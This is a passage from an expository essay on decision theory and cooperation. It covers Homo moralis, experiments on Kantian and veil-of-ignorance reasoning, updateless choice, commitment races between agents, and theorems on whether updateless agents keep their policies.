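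If the weight is 0.6 and the other player defects, an altruist also defects, because defecting is worth 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6 to her and cooperating only 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5. Homo moralis values defecting in both roles at 1 and cooperating in both at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so she switches to cooperating. She can change her whole plan, whereas an altruist compares acts in one role at a time. Dai's first version of updateless decision theory had a limitation similar to the altruist's, because it chose an output for each input separately.

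The formula for Homo moralis also describes a selfish evidential agent who assigns probability κ to her partner adopting whatever plan she does, and otherwise expects him to stick to the equilibrium plan. Someone like Nora would therefore behave in equilibrium like an altruist, provided she chose before learning her role. But κ is part of what Homo moralis wants, whereas for Nora it is a belief about her partner. If each learns what her partner has done, Nora no longer has a reason to help, but Homo moralis still gives weight to what would happen if her partner acted as she does.

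Laslier also shows that altruists gain nothing from choosing before the coin toss, because their equilibria are the same either way. This is compatible with Christiano's argument, which involves an altruist with many copies who choose as she does. In Laslier's games, an altruist doesn't treat her choice as evidence about anyone else's.

### Measuring the two motives

Altruists and Homo moralis often act alike, so telling them apart requires situations where they would choose differently. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, looked for such differences in a laboratory experiment with 136 people at Tilburg University. Each person played six prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. In each game, one player moved first and the other responded. Participants chose what they would do in each role, knowing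 they were equally likely to get either, and stated what they expected others to do.

One of the trust games shows how such choices can separate the motives. If the first player declines to invest, both get 30 points. If she invests, the second player can keep most of the proceeds, leaving her with 10 and himself with 90, or share them so that both get 50. Suppose sharing gave each of them 70 instead. A first player who is sure her partner won't share should ignore this change if she cares only about what they will both actually get. But a Homo moralis player who would share in his place has more reason to invest, because she considers what would happen if he acted as she does. If she doesn't mind being behind, the κ above which she invests falls from one third to one fifth.

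Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated three weights for each person: a dislike of having less than the other player, a dislike of having more, and κ. A pure altruist would dislike having more but like the other player to be ahead. The main analysis excluded 24 people with extreme estimates. Treating the other 112 as a single type gave the following weights.

| Assumed attitude to risk | Dislike of having less | Dislike of having more | κ |
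|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Averse to risk | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.20 |

Whether participants seemed to care about a partner who had less depended on how they were assumed to feel about risk. In an ultimatum game, for example, the first player may propose an equal split because she is generous, or because she is afraid that the other player will reject an unequal one. The model with risk aversion fitted the choices considerably better. With or without risk aversion, the typical participant was not a pure altruist, since people disliked having less than their partner.

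The estimate of κ was positive under both assumptions. When van Leeuwen and Alger divided people into two or three types and assumed indifference to risk, they estimated κ at between 0.09 and 0.15 for every type. With a κ of 0.10 and no other motive, the unhurt hiker would be indifferent between helping and not helping.

The evidence that κ helps to explain individual behaviour is weaker. When people were assumed to be indifferent to risk, a model fitted to each person's choices in 17 games predicted 55.5 percent of choices in the remaining game with κ and 55.2 percent without it. A purely selfish model predicted 48.8 percent. Under a criterion that penalises extra parameters, the best model for each individual included κ for only 21 of the 112 people, and the dislike of having more for 77. Allowing for risk aversion made κ more useful for prediction in models with one or two types. The data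 therefore suggest that many people are moved a little by the thought "what if everyone did this?", but don't show how strongly it moves any particular person.

### Moral judgments after imagining a veil

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven other experiments, with more than 6,000 participants, on whether thinking selfishly from behind a veil of ignorance changes people's moral judgments. One used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley would save five others. Some participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six people, and said whether, from a purely selfish point of view, they would want someone to push the man. Pushing would give them a five in six chance of living, and not pushing would give them a one in six chance. They then judged the ordinary version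 of the dilemma, and were more likely to approve of pushing than people who had not done the exercise.

This might have happened only because the exercise made people think about probabilities or take another person's perspective. To check, the researchers asked 735 people about a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by swerving into a wall and killing its passenger. One group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger, as they would if they were equally likely to be anyone involved. The other group imagined a nine in ten chance. The first group was later more willing to approve of a car that minimised deaths, so the impartial odds made a difference. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect when people chose between a more and a less effective charity for a real donation.

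*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias in resource allocation* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) used a case in which participants' own interests were easier to see. A hospital has one ventilator left when a 65-year-old arrives, followed moments later by a 25-year-old. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Some participants first imagined having an even chance of being either patient. All participants then judged whether the doctor could acceptably give the ventilator to the younger one. The larger of two studies analysed responses from 1,256 people who had passed its comprehension checks.

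| Participant's age | Approved without the exercise | Approved after the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The exercise brought the oldest participants' judgments into line with everyone else's. Only 37 people over 60 completed it and passed the checks, so the 62 percent figure is imprecise. When those who failed the checks are included, the rise is still large, from 33 to 55 percent.

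These results suggest that asking people what they would want for themselves, if they didn't know which position they would be in, can make their moral judgments more impartial. They don't show that the older participants came to care more about the young. Someone can approve of a rule because it seems fair without feeling more concern for the person it saves.

Researchers disagree about whether such findings also support a moral theory. Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that they further support consequentialism. Huang and colleagues were more cautious in the ventilator study, saying that their data could not definitively answer moral questions. Paulo and Pölzler (2020) argue in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments* that widespread agreement behind the veil can count as evidence for a moral judgment if the veil is effective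 and robust. Even then, we can't learn much from these dilemmas about Rawls's preference for helping the worst off. In the footbridge case, somebody dies whatever happens, so the worst outcome is about equally bad either way.

Neither set of experiments tests what a rational selfish person should do after learning her position. In the Tilburg games, people chose for both roles before knowing which they would get, and even a causal decision theorist agrees that they should plan for both. Participants in the veil experiments knew they were only imagining their uncertainty. Experimenters could ask people to pay after they had drawn the losing role, but if they all paid, a causal decision theorist could still call them kind or mistaken, just as she could with the six of Hofstadter's friends who cooperated.

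## How much should an agent ignore when it chooses a policy?

In the ventilator experiment, the researchers chose the participants' standpoint, that of someone with an even chance of being either patient. An agent that chooses its own policy must also choose its standpoint, by deciding which of the things it knows to ignore. An agent that ignores more may find reason to help more people.

### One flood and four standpoints

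Suppose a storm has flooded a valley, and Irene, whose house stayed dry, can help any of four people. Helping someone costs her $10 and is worth $100 to that person. She cares only about herself, follows evidential decision theory, and thinks all four reason much as she does.

Pavel lives in the next valley. He is now deciding whether to spend $10 to send Irene tools worth $100 to her, and she has heard nothing from him. Quinn lives across the river. A week ago, forecasters said the storm would flood one bank or the other, with an even chance for each, and it flooded his. Rosa lives on a plain that floods every year, while Irene was born on a hill and has always known that she was. Stefan's house is dry, but he has lost a shrine that he wants back as much as the others want $100, though Irene thinks it is worthless.

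If Irene uses everything she knows now, she helps only Pavel, because the other three aren't deciding whether to help her. Her choice is still evidence about Pavel's, and if her influence on him is 0.5, helping him is worth 0.5 × $100 − $10 = $40 to her.

Irene could instead use only what she knew on the day of the forecast, when she could first have committed herself. Like the two hikers before their coin toss, she stood to gain that day from a policy of helping whoever was unlucky, provided Quinn would have followed it too. The policy was worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 to her, so she helps Quinn as well. She still doesn't help Rosa, because there was never a day when Irene might have turned out to live on the plain.

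To have a reason to help Rosa, Irene needs a prior that comes before all her evidence, including the fact that she was born on a hill. If this prior gives her an even chance of having been born in either place, helping Rosa is also worth $45. But this prior doesn't give her a reason to help Stefan, because if she had been born in his house with her own tastes, she wouldn't have wanted a shrine. She helps him only if she also ignores what she values.

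| What Irene uses | Pavel | Quinn | Rosa | Stefan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything she knows now | helps | – | – | – |
| What she knew when she could first have committed | helps | helps | – | – |
| A prior that comes before all her evidence | helps | helps | helps | – |
| The same prior, without knowing her own values | helps | helps | helps | helps |

The probabilities in the prior matter as much as the information it leaves out. If Irene's prior gives her a probability *p* of having been born on the plain, a policy of helping Rosa is worth *p* × $100 − (1 − *p*) × $10. That is positive only if *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. If *p* is lower, Irene has no reason to help Rosa, even if she ignores everything she knows about herself.

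If Player 1 on the donation ladder has always been first, she is like Irene facing Rosa. The unlucky owner of the cake maker is like Irene facing Quinn.

### The case for using what you know

William MacAskill argues for acting on present knowledge in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), using a case called Bomb. Someone must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, which will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her choice and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, and left a note explaining that the prediction was Right. The person choosing is happy, she is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her actions again.

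Causal and evidential theorists both tell her to pay the $100. Functional decision theory recommends taking Left, because if her way of deciding led to Left, it would have done so in the simulation too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill finds this absurd. He proposes a principle called *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which someone who is certain of each option's outcome must choose the best one. He adds that a similar principle could cover people who are only nearly certain.

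In this case, she has no reputation to protect and no future dealings to consider. Only another possible self, who never sees a bomb, would save the $100. When Irene helps Quinn, she also accepts a sure loss because of how things might have gone, but she loses only $10 and a real person benefits.

One can also object that nobody has to step behind a veil of ignorance. A commenter on LessWrong argued this in a discussion of what we owe to people born much later. She cares about other people, but not impartially. She accepts that it can make sense to help someone who, if things had gone differently, would have been deciding by similar reasoning whether to help her. But people born much later may differ so much from us that there was hardly any chance of her being one of them. Irene could similarly say that nobody with her character could have been born on the plain, so *p* is close to zero.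 The commenter added that if there is a good argument for sharing with future people, a superintelligent AI acting for her would find it, so she doesn't need to commit now.

An agent who updates can avoid making plans she later abandons, which advocates of updateless choice often complain about, by predicting what she will do later and planning around it. Philosophers call this *sophisticated choice*. On the day of the forecast, a sophisticated Irene foresees that she won't help Quinn if his bank floods, so she never plans to. Her plans are consistent, and she hasn't ignored anything. But she isn't satisfied with the way she chooses, because if she could turn herself into someone who would help, and expected Quinn to do the same, she would do so that day.

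### The updateless reply

Defenders of updateless choice reply that Bomb should be judged by the odds of ending up in it. An agent whose policy is to take Left, even if she sees the bomb, loses nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, while one whose policy is to take Right almost always pays $100. By the prior, Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10<sup>26</sup>. On this view, a person who regrets her policy when she sees the bomb is like a gambler who regrets taking a bet with excellent odds because she lost.

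This shows that taking Left follows from a coherent standard. It doesn't fully answer MacAskill, because the gambler can't take back her bet, while the person looking at the bomb can still take Right.

Bomb also doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If she saw an empty Left box, a better policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. The predictor then sees her take Left and, barring a mistake, doesn't put a bomb there. If the predictor does make a mistake, the agent loses only $100. An updateless agent would follow this policy, so in this version it would take Right on seeing the bomb, as MacAskill recommends.

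If the simulated person did see a bomb, the person choosing can't tell whether she is real. A selfish person can reason that if she is the simulation, she will vanish whatever she does, and if she is real, Left will kill her, so she should take Right. An updateless agent can't easily reason this way, because its formula assigns a value to each possible world as a whole and doesn't pick out either copy as "me". The commenter who pointed this out thought it was no great problem for AI systems, since nobody needs to make them selfish, but that it might be a problem for humans, who plausibly are selfish. So if Irene chooses by a prior that comes before all her evidence, she may be changing her interests more than pursuing them.

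An agent can also partly ignore a fact. In a smaller version of the counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 and would have paid only $101. A fully updateless agent still pays, because the policy is worth an average of 50 cents before the coin toss. An agent who gives half weight to gains in a world she knows is not hers refuses this offer but accepts the original one, in which Omega would have paid $10,000. Irene would help Quinn if she gave more than a tenth of full weight to what she would have gained from his help.

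Schmied suggests thinking of choices like taking Left as cooperation with one's past self. Taken literally, this gives Irene a reason to help Quinn, because last week she would have wanted to be someone who helps him, but no reason to help Rosa, because Irene has no past self who might have been born on the plain.

### Which past self, and how much forgetting?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doesn't think violating Guaranteed Payoffs is decisive, and he would happily pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. He is more worried that nobody has said which state of knowledge an agent should judge its policies from.

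If you choose a policy by rewinding your beliefs, you have to decide how far back to go. As a child, you knew very little and may have belonged to a religion that you now reject. If Irene's parents taught her that floods only strike the wicked, her childhood self might have chosen never to help flood victims. If you go back to before you were born, you have to say what an unborn soul knows, and whether that includes logic. You could instead imagine a superintelligent version of your younger self, but it would also have to forget some things, such as what is in the boxes.

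The right state of knowledge may also be one that nobody has ever been in. Carlsmith describes a counterfactual mugging that depends on whether a certain digit of pi is odd or even. To want to pay, you need to know about Omega's offer but not about the digit, and you may never have been in that position. Reasoning from what you knew when you could first have committed yourself doesn't help in such a case.

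Even if we agreed on a standpoint, it might be impossible to work out which policy is best from there. Carlsmith notes that the best policy for the hitchhiker might be to refuse the lift, to discourage his younger self from setting out into the desert. This uncertainty makes it hard to act on a very early prior, but not on a recent one like Irene's, since she knows exactly what the forecast said last week.

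*Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a reply to Carlsmith's essay, suggests a possible principled limit on how much to ignore. It treats two exact copies as both being you until they observe different things. So an agent could ignore only what it has observed since its observations and its copies' began to differ. But this would cover only Irene's own copies, because she and Quinn have been seeing different things all their lives.

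Mathematical facts are harder to ignore than observations. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Abram Demski says that an agent facing Omega's question about a digit should ignore enough logic to pay, but not so much that it no longer understands the problem and acts at random. He sees no clear line between enough and too much. He is more confident that we want an agent to act updatelessly when the agent itself benefits, as the hitchhiker does, than when the benefits go to versions of itself that it no longer believes exist.

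Keeping to a prior forever also has strange results. In Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Omega comes back a week after the mugging, asks for money again, and explains that the offer depends on the same coin toss. The prior still gives heads and tails an even chance, so an agent who paid the first time has the same reason to pay again. If Omega asked for $100 every week, she would pay $5,200 in a year because of one toss whose result she had known since the first week.

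### Ignoring your own values

Stefan's shrine shows when Christiano is right to suspect that ignoring your own values and influencing people with other values differ only in words.

If Irene doesn't know whether she is the person who wants the shrine or the one who could help rebuild it, and gives each an even chance, a policy of helping is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. If she knows that she doesn't want the shrine, she may still reason that helping Stefan makes people like him more likely to help with things that she wants and they think worthless. If her influence on their choice is *d*, helping is worth *d* × $100 − $10. When *d* is 1, both lines of reasoning favor helping whenever the benefit is greater than the cost. But when *d* is 0.05, she expects to lose $5 by helping, whereas an agent that ignores its values still expects to gain $45.

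The two lines of reasoning differ because an agent who ignores her values assumes that one policy covers both her and Stefan, so their choices are perfectly linked. Under the other line of reasoning, she has to estimate how strong the link is. Carlsmith imagines that someone copies him and changes the copy's values, so that he wants to build utopias and the copy wants to make paperclips. If their choices still match, he should cooperate, and either line of reasoning can explain why. But two people who are only somewhat alike could agree about everything else and still disagree about whether to help.

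An agent that ignores its values also needs to know how likely it was to have each set of values. For example, if Irene had only a 5 percent chance of being someone who wants a shrine, and was otherwise the person who could help, the policy would lose her $4.50. Choosing these probabilities settles how much each value system counts, so the agent still has to solve the problem of compromise weights.

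### Commitment races

An agent that fixes its policy early knows little when it chooses. Martín Soto argued in 2024 that this creates a trade-off that no decision theory has removed. Learning helps an agent act well in situations it didn't foresee, but if its actions depend on what it learns, it can lose the benefits of commitment.

Soto illustrates this with the game of Chicken. Suppose two agents are dividing a prize. If they split it evenly, they get 2 each. If one insists on all of it and the other gives in, they get 4 and 0. If both insist, they fight and lose 6 each. An agent that waits to see what the other does and then makes the best response will never fight. But another agent that knows this can insist on everything and get it.

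Now suppose each agent thinks that if it commits to insisting, the other has a 90 percent chance of giving in. Committing is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3, which is better than an even split. Thinking longer is risky, because it might reveal that the other agent has already committed, and then giving in would be the best response. So both agents commit immediately, and each loses 6.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, used the term *commitment race* for this pressure to commit before others do. He thinks such races are especially dangerous for agents that become updateless, because becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He was later glad that he couldn't really bind himself, though an AI might be able to bind itself by changing its own code.

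This can go wrong even when the agents are trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies. One thinks that asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If two of three agents share a goal and the first AI represents it, that AI will ask for two thirds of the gains, while the second will ask for half. Each thinks the other is a bully, and they go to war.

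Soto argues that an agent that learned everything first and then decided what to ignore would still be open to exploitation, because its decision would depend on what it had learned. If the decision didn't depend on that, the agent would simply be updateless.

Another suggestion, from a commenter, is that an agent should ignore what it observes but use everything it works out by thinking. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, though it would refuse to pay in the version of the mugging with a digit of pi. Irene would then help Quinn if the weather decided which bank flooded, but not if engineers had chosen the bank by calculating a digit of pi, even though he would need help just as much. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between observing and calculating. Even if there is one, he sees no guarantee that other agents would respect it and give up the advantages of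 committing early.

Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness or roughly the same veil. If they don't, agents that are all willing to help may still not help one another. Suppose Irene uses a prior that comes before all her evidence, while people elsewhere go back only to their last forecast and help their Quinns but not their Rosas. Irene then helps Rosa under a policy that nobody in the other position would have followed for Irene.

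Evolution or AI training might favour one kind of agent over another, but Soto finds it hard to say which. An updateless agent risks a lot on its prior, like a gambler who bets everything whenever the odds are good, and it may not last long. An agent that always makes the best response avoids fights, but others may take most of what it has.

### Is an updateless agent afraid to learn?

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updatelessness doesn't mean refusing to learn. In his view, an updateless agent can learn anything and then react as its past self would have wanted, which protects it from being harmed by what it learns. It should never fear information, unless another agent harms its own interests to punish it for knowing things.

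Soto agreed, and conceded that he may have caricatured updateless agents as scared of information. He said the real question is whether an agent lets its *action* depend on what it learns. The agent has to decide this using its prior, and no rule gives the right answer for every prior. Agents with different priors will decide differently and may then fail to coordinate, like the two AIs with different ideas of fairness.

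Yudkowsky is right that information needn't hurt an updateless agent, judged by its own prior. In the prize example, though, the agents fought because each was wrong about the other and had committed before finding out. Neither had to avoid information for this to happen. Yudkowsky's point would rule out such a fight only if superintelligences came to share a prior, or at least ideas of fairness, before they committed.

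Soto also questions the assumption that superintelligences would be clever enough to find a way to coordinate. Becoming more capable makes some tasks easier, such as beating a human at Go, but it doesn't make it easier for an agent to beat a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy, since better reasoners find new ways to cooperate but also new ways to cheat.

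### Revising the standpoint

An agent might avoid some bad commitments by changing its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) develops theories on which an agent does this and then checks whether its plan is still best by the revised prior. For example, an agent may have chosen whom to help before it had thought of distant civilisations or AI systems. An open-minded agent can consider them when the idea comes up, whereas an agent that keeps strictly to its old prior has no policy for them, or a poor one.

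Others can exploit an open-minded agent by choosing which new ideas to show it. *Open-minded updatelessness* proves that an agent can't always be both impossible to exploit in this way and optimal by its revised prior. The paper defends optimality, even though this sometimes leaves the agent exploitable. Soto thinks open-mindedness doesn't remove the trade-off between learning and commitment, but may help an agent find safer commitments.

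If commitments do clash, agents may still be able to limit the damage with a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how they deal with conflict that leaves nobody worse off. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues, who give conditions under which every agent would choose the same improvement. No agent then ends up worse off than if it had given in completely to the others' demands. But if such an arrangement is harder to reach once one side has moved, an agent that waits too long could miss the chance.

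### Would an updateless agent keep its own policy?

An agent that chooses a standpoint and a policy might later want to rewrite itself and drop both. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when it would have no reason to. They say a property of an agent *tiles* if the agent isn't motivated to change it over time, and they sketch proofs of three theorems about updateless agents.

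One theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once in a fair world, meaning one where a policy's expected value depends only on the outward behaviour it leads to. Suppose that under one policy, a robot rewires its own circuits and then acts differently. Under another, it only pretends to rewire them and then acts just as the rewired robot would. Both policies have the same value in a fair world, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

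Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust its later decisions. Real agents have to work some things out as they arise. The other two theorems therefore concern Dai's first version of the theory, in which the agent chooses its response to each observation separately. One assumes that these separate choices never leave the agent with a worse overall policy. Demski and colleagues admit that this practically assumes the trust they wanted to explain.

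The last theorem is more realistic in that the agent knows it will use the same decision rule later, but not which choice the rule will produce. But the proof needs other strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change only one other choice, and can't set off further modifications. The agent must also expect its later choice to be at least as good as the best choice it could make now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

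All three theorems judge a policy by the agent's own prior. An updateless Irene will help Rosa if she gives herself a 50 percent chance of having been born on the plain and refuse if she gives herself a 5 percent chance, and in either case she will see no reason to change. An agent stuck with a bad prior can therefore still satisfy the theorems. The theorems also don't show that an agent that updates should become updateless, and Finnveden's evidential agent did not want an updateless successor.

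A bad prior is a particular danger for agents that are uncertain about logic. Demski and colleagues call such an agent's prior "terrible" because its first beliefs about what follows from what may be almost arbitrary. They want the agent to act as if it had updated whenever that helps, and they illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging that uses a biased coin.

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every degree of bias equally likely at first. An agent sees ten practice tosses, all heads, so the chance of heads on the next toss is 11/12. If that toss lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Whether the agent should pay depends on what Omega's prediction takes into account.

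| If the coin lands tails, Omega considers | Expected gain from paying after ten heads | Expected cost | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent would do after these ten tosses | 1/12 × $100 = $8.33 | 11/12 × $10 = $9.17 | refuse |
| How likely the agent was to pay, over all the practice tosses it might have seen | ½ × $100 = $50 | 11/12 × $10 = $9.17 | pay |

In the first row, an updateless agent uses the evidence as an ordinary agent would. In the second row, paying after ten heads also raises the reward in worlds where the practice tosses came out differently, so the agent calculates the gain using an even chance of tails.

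This suggests a partial answer to how much Irene should ignore. She should ignore a fact only if the choice she is trying to influence doesn't depend on it. Suppose the forecast had given her bank only a 5 percent chance of flooding, although the two banks flood equally often over the years. If what Quinn would have done for her depends on what she would do after that particular forecast, she should use the forecast, and helping him loses her $4.50 on average. If it depends instead on how she would act across all forecasts, she should go by the long-run odds and help.

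Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to extend this to facts that an agent learns by thinking. A coin toss is a definite event whose possible results an agent can list in advance. When an agent thinks for longer, its beliefs change without any such event, and it is unclear what would count as an observation to use or ignore.
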